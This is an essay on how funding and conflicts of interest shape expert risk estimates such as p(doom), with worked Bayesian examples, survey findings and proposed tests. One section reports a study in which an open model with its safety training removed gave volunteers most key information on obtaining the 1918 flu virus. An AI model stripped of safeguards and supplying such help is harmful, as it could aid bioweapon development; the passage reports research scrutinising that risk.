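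The man with the most to lose produced the most extreme estimate, and it suited his interests. That fits a funding effect, but it fits other explanations equally well. People who run a laboratory every day see the precautions working and know details that outsiders miss. They may also trust their colleagues too much, even with no money at stake. Both estimates used published data and simple multiplication, but the choice of which laboratories to count as similar and an assumption about independence were enough to change the result from a serious danger to a practical impossibility.

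### Open AI models and bioterrorism

In the November 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn claimed that philanthropic money was distorting a newer debate about pandemics. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run and alter the models. Several papers had argued that this could help terrorists make biological weapons. 1a3orn argued that the papers did not support the restrictions they were used to justify, and that much of the work came from groups funded by Open Philanthropy.

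One target of 1a3orn's criticism was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, from a group around the biologist Kevin Esvelt. They asked volunteers to try to learn how to obtain the 1918 flu virus by questioning both an ordinary open model and a copy with its safety training removed. The ordinary model mostly refused, and the altered one gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. 1a3orn's main objection was that no group worked without a model. If the volunteers could have found the same information with a search engine, the experiment showed that safety training is easy to remove, but not that the model made an attack more likely.

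This is the same flaw as in a drug trial without a control group. The criticism is correct, though the paper's defenders reasonably reply that its title asked about future models. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so waiting for proof that a model is dangerous means waiting until it is too late to withhold it. That is an argument for caution, but it doesn't depend on the experiment.

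The charge against the funder weakened in January 2024, when the research organisation RAND published a study with the missing control. Some teams planned imaginary biological attacks with a language model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. RAND had also received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, yet it published a finding that suited the donor's critics.

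One such result can't show that the foundation's grantees are unbiased on average, just as one unfavourable trial can't show that a drug company's research is unbiased. Both experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, so they provide little evidence about the present danger. Later estimates depend heavily on what the models can do. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected that to take years, but tests suggested that a model had already done it.

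## Discounting an estimate for its funding, and testing for the effect

Many people would say that an expert's funding has no bearing on whether the expert is right. Introductory logic textbooks call the opposite assumption a fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, in which someone answers an argument by alleging a selfish motive or bias (*Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) describes this view in order to dispute it). If a paper lists three steps by which AI could escape human control, each step is as plausible as it would be if someone else had paid for the paper.

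Mela (2024), in *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, makes this complaint on behalf of researchers who work with food companies. He argues that these ties stigmatize them personally and lead others to downgrade or exclude their evidence, even though research quality can be assessed objectively. He compares an imaginary consultant, who declares company fees as a conflict of interest, with an imaginary campaigner, whose publicly funded career depends on showing that some food is harmful. The campaigner declares no conflict but has more to lose if the food turns out to be harmless.

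The objection is right about arguments but not about testimony. Readers can check an argument's reasons for themselves, whereas accepting testimony means believing something because a particular person believes it. Funding is irrelevant to whether an argument is valid, but it does bear on how much weight testimony deserves. The website Fallacy Files draws the same distinction and says it is not fallacious to point out that a witness stands to gain from testifying.

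A p(doom) of 10% given without reasoning is almost entirely testimony. An estimate that multiplies the chances of several steps is only partly testimony, because readers can judge whether the steps make sense but usually have to take the expert's word for each number. They should assess the reasoning on its merits and discount only the part they take on trust. Mela's campaigner is still a good reason to discount for interests other than money. Someone who has written a book predicting extinction has a reputation at stake, whoever pays their salary.

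### Working out a discount

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk of some catastrophe is high, by an agreed definition. An independent expert says "high" 80% of the time when the risk is high and 30% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the risk would be high in 50, and the expert would say so in 40 of them. The expert would also say "high" in 285 of the other 950. The risk is therefore high in 40 of the 325 cases where the expert says it is, and the reader should raise their estimate from 5% to 12.3%.

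A sponsored expert who leans towards "high" might say it 90% of the time when the risk is high and 60% of the time when it isn't. That gives 45 correct warnings and 570 false alarms, so the same statement raises the reader's probability of high risk only to 7.3%.

| Expert | Says "high" if risk is high | Says "high" if it isn't | Reader's belief after "high" | Reader's belief after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
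| Independent | 80% | 30% | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| Leans towards "high" | 90% | 60% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Leans towards "low" | 40% | 10% | 17.4% | 3.4% |
| Equally likely to lean either way | 65% | 35% | 8.9% | 2.8% |

An answer of "low" from the sponsored expert who leans towards "high" is slightly stronger evidence than "low" from the independent expert, because it goes against the sponsored expert's lean. Ignoring all funded experts would therefore throw away some good evidence. An answer of "high" from an expert whose employer would prefer "low" is the most persuasive warning in the table. The last row covers an expert whose sponsor has an unclear preference, as AI companies often do. Both of that expert's answers deserve less weight than an independent expert's, but they still count as evidence.

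These rates are invented, and no study has measured them for p(doom). Measuring them would take many cases in which we know the right answer. Even for passive smoking, we know how often reviewers with tobacco ties denied a real harm, but not how often they would deny harm from a harmless product. The discount is also sensitive to the rates. If the sponsored expert's rates were 80% and 35%, an answer of "high" would move the reader's estimate to 10.7%, so a critic or a defender can get nearly any discount by choosing the rates.

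Selection calls for a different calculation. If a foundation funds only people who already say "high", its grantees will say "high" whether or not the risk is high, so hearing it from one of them should leave the reader's estimate at 5%. The reader needs to know how many qualified people said "high" before the foundation chose among them.

How much the experts' answers change the reader's estimate also depends on whether the experts are biased for the same reason. If ten sponsored experts all said "high" and their errors were independent, the estimate would rise from 5% to 75%. If the same funder biased them all, the other nine answers would add much less to the first.

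### How readers discount in practice

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, measured how much people discount research when they learn of a conflict of interest. They surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Participants read short descriptions of nine findings and rated how much they believed each one. Participants then learned of a randomly chosen conflict, such as a consulting fee, and said how it changed their trust.

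Trust fell by 28% on average. The size of a payment made little difference. For a study of a trading strategy, a consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37% and a fee of $1 million lowered it by 44%. Control over the paper mattered more, as trust fell by 52% when a company that supplied the data could review the paper before release, and rose by 12% when the company had given up that right. Trust fell by only 12% when an author had already written a book supporting the same conclusion, so readers seem to worry much less than Mela does about intellectual commitments.

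The percentages are less precise than they look because people answered in words. Barrios and colleagues counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% drop and "seriously" less as a 50% drop. When they had a language model assign the numbers, it chose 50% and 75%. The comparisons between conflicts are more reliable than the overall size of the drop in trust.

A 28% fall in trust also understates the full discount, because people who know that some papers are conflicted already trust every paper a little less. If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the full discount is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)). About 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review* had a potential conflict. With *r* at 0.28 and *λ* at 0.39, the full discount is 0.39, so a conflicted paper is worth 61% as much as an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

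To find out whether readers discount by the right amount, Barrios and colleagues applied a model much like the worked example to the papers on central banks' bond buying. The model implied that trust should fall by 16%. They compared this with the 14.5% fall their survey found when an author had been an expert witness for the US government. That figure is the average of an 8% fall when the survey didn't mention the witness's pay and a 21% fall when it did, so the match is less close than it seems. The calculation also treats the whole gap between central bankers and academics as bias, although some of it may come from selection or better knowledge.

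Economists were more lenient towards their own specialities. Trust in a study of supermarket mergers fell by 23% among specialists in industrial competition and by 39% among specialists in finance when its author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company. Trust in the trading study fell by 15% among finance specialists and by 36% among competition specialists when its author had received a $1 million consulting fee. Barrios and colleagues think that researchers are reluctant to admit bias in close colleagues. Specialists may also know that these ties do less harm than outsiders imagine, and we can't tell from the survey which group is right. If AI researchers behave in the same way, the people who best understand an estimate of AI risk will also discount it least.

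People may not act as they say they would in a survey. Barrios and colleagues cite Leuz and others, who studied a service that recommends important new research to family doctors. Disclosed industry ties lowered a paper's chance of being recommended by only 7% to 16.5%.

Readers can't discount for a sponsor they never hear about. In a reply on the website ProMarket, Stucke and Bentley point out that later work often repeats a biased result without citing its source. Their example is the idea that American competition law exists to protect consumer welfare, which the Supreme Court took from a 1978 book by Robert Bork. More than 400 later decisions cited the standard, but only 16 cited the book. Similarly, a p(doom) can pass from a survey to a book and then to a news story that doesn't mention who funded the survey.

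### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which 147 students took part in estimating the value of coins in jars. Some were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, received one adviser's written suggestion, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the other student's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

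| Averages for jars worth $18.16 on average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

When a note told the guessers that their adviser gained from high guesses, the advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The guessers discounted the advice more after the warning, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because people tended to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth than without the warning, and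 the guessers earned less.

Most students undervalued the coins, which makes the test awkward because discounting inflated advice could move a guess further from the true value. A second experiment, in which 261 people guessed the sale prices of local houses, avoided this problem. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $255,000.

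Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when advisers can build a reputation or people can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the point applies well to p(doom). Nobody can show that an expert who says 20% really believes 5%, and no outcome will expose the exaggeration in time to damage the expert's reputation. But the students knew they were inflating their advice for money, whereas an AI researcher may sincerely believe a biased estimate. If so, disclosure would give the researcher less reason to exaggerate on purpose than it gave the students.

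Disclosure is still useful, because readers can't discount an estimate for funding they don't know about. But the experiments suggest that it is a poor substitute for finding out whether funding changes estimates, and by how much.

### Naming a sponsor at random

The most direct test would adapt the experiment by Murrie's team on forensic psychologists. Researchers would ask AI experts for the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe and tell each expert, at random, that the sponsor was an AI-safety foundation, an AI company or a university with no position on the question. Comparing the other two groups with the university group would show which sponsor had shifted the estimates, which the original experiment couldn't do. To avoid lying to the experts, each sponsor could pay for its own third of the interviews.

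If estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, as in the earlier example of selection, researchers would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a sponsor effect that multiplied the odds by 1.5. At the $50 per person that AI Impacts paid, three groups, or 645 people, would cost about $32,000, plus staff time. If 15% of those invited took part, as in the AI Impacts survey, the researchers would have to contact about 4,300 experts. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the number of participants, the payments and the number of invitations would all be four times as large.

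The main weakness of this test is that reading a sponsor's name probably influences people much less than depending on that sponsor for a career. A clear difference would be strong evidence that sponsorship can shift stated probabilities, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence that ten years of grants have no effect. The sponsor's name could also affect who replies. Naming the sponsor only after people have agreed to take part would reduce that problem, though some might still drop out.

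Researchers have already run versions of this test on related questions. The closest is Otzipka and Volbert's experiment on witness credibility, where the client had no clear effect on the probabilities people gave. Barrios and colleagues also randomly assigned conflicts of interest, but they measured readers' trust, not the judgment of the people with the conflict.

### Following people before and after the money

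A second test would follow the same people for years. An independent group could ask all applicants for a grant or job to give a confidential estimate before the decision, and again one and three years later. The fairest comparison would be between successful applicants and those who narrowly missed out, because the two groups should start with similar beliefs and abilities.

Suppose successful and unsuccessful grant applicants both start by putting the risk at 8%, and three years later the successful ones say 14% and the others 12%. The odds have risen by a factor of 1.87 in the first group and 1.57 in the second. Most of the rise would then be unrelated to the grant, and might reflect news about AI. The grant would account for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

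This would be the best test of whether a career changes beliefs, but it would be slow and would need the funder's help. A single grant round may have too few applicants who narrowly missed funding, and some of them will find money from a similar donor. Applicants may also have adjusted their views to suit the funder before the first interview. A grant also pays for time to study the risk, so even a clear effect could come from learning rather than loyalty. Asking people what evidence changed their minds would help a little, though the forensic psychologists' confidence in their own objectivity suggests that these accounts aren't very reliable.

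A cheaper version could use panels that already question the same experts repeatedly, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. The organisers would only have to record who employs and funds each member, and wait for some to change jobs.

According to Barrios and colleagues, Zingales found that economists who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as other economists to disagree that chief executives are typically overpaid. Serving on a board may have changed their opinion, or companies may have invited economists who already held that view. Knowing how they answered before their appointments could help distinguish between these explanations.

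### Comparing anonymous and public answers

A third test could be modeled on the coin experiment, in which each adviser gave advice and also wrote down a private estimate, earning a bonus if the private estimate was accurate. The gap between the advice and the private estimate shows how far advisers misreported their beliefs. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested values about $7 above their private estimates, compared with less than $1 for advisers without a conflict.

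In a survey on AI risk, researchers could tell a random half of the experts that their names, employers and answers would be published, and promise the others anonymity. If company staff gave lower risk estimates when named than when anonymous, while university staff gave the same estimates either way, that would suggest pressure from employers. Comparing the AI Impacts survey's anonymous answers with interviews or blog posts would be a poor substitute for random assignment, because people who choose to speak publicly may hold unusual views.

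Such a survey need not cost much more than an ordinary one. Getting people to answer under their own names would be the hard part. An AI company might forbid its employees to do so, and the most cautious employees would refuse, so the researchers would have to report how many people left each group. Experts in a small field may also doubt that anyone can keep them anonymous. Unlike the students with the coins, they can't be rewarded for accuracy, because nobody would survive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Most importantly, if money has changed what people believe, the two answers will agree.

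### Registering commissioned estimates

Pre-registration, as used for drug trials, could help detect sponsors who publish only the estimates they like. Anyone who commissions a survey or expert panel on catastrophic risk would first enter it in a public register. The entry would list the sponsor, the exact questions, the rule for choosing experts, the method for combining their answers and a date for publishing the results. Outsiders could then see which results never appeared. If sponsors later released the missing results, researchers could compare them with the published ones, as Oostrom did with unpublished drug trials.

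A register of every commissioned estimate would be cheap to run, and each entry would take a few hours. Some researchers, including AI Impacts and Barrios and colleagues, already register individual studies, but a full register would also show how many estimates each sponsor had paid for.

Medical journals and regulators enforce registration of drug trials, but a think tank can publish a p(doom) on its own website. A sponsor could also ask experts for their views informally, then register only the panel whose answers it expected to like. Journalists and governments could reduce this problem by refusing to rely on unregistered panels, though they would also ignore some honest ones. A register would still miss the many estimates that nobody commissions, such as one an executive gives in a podcast.
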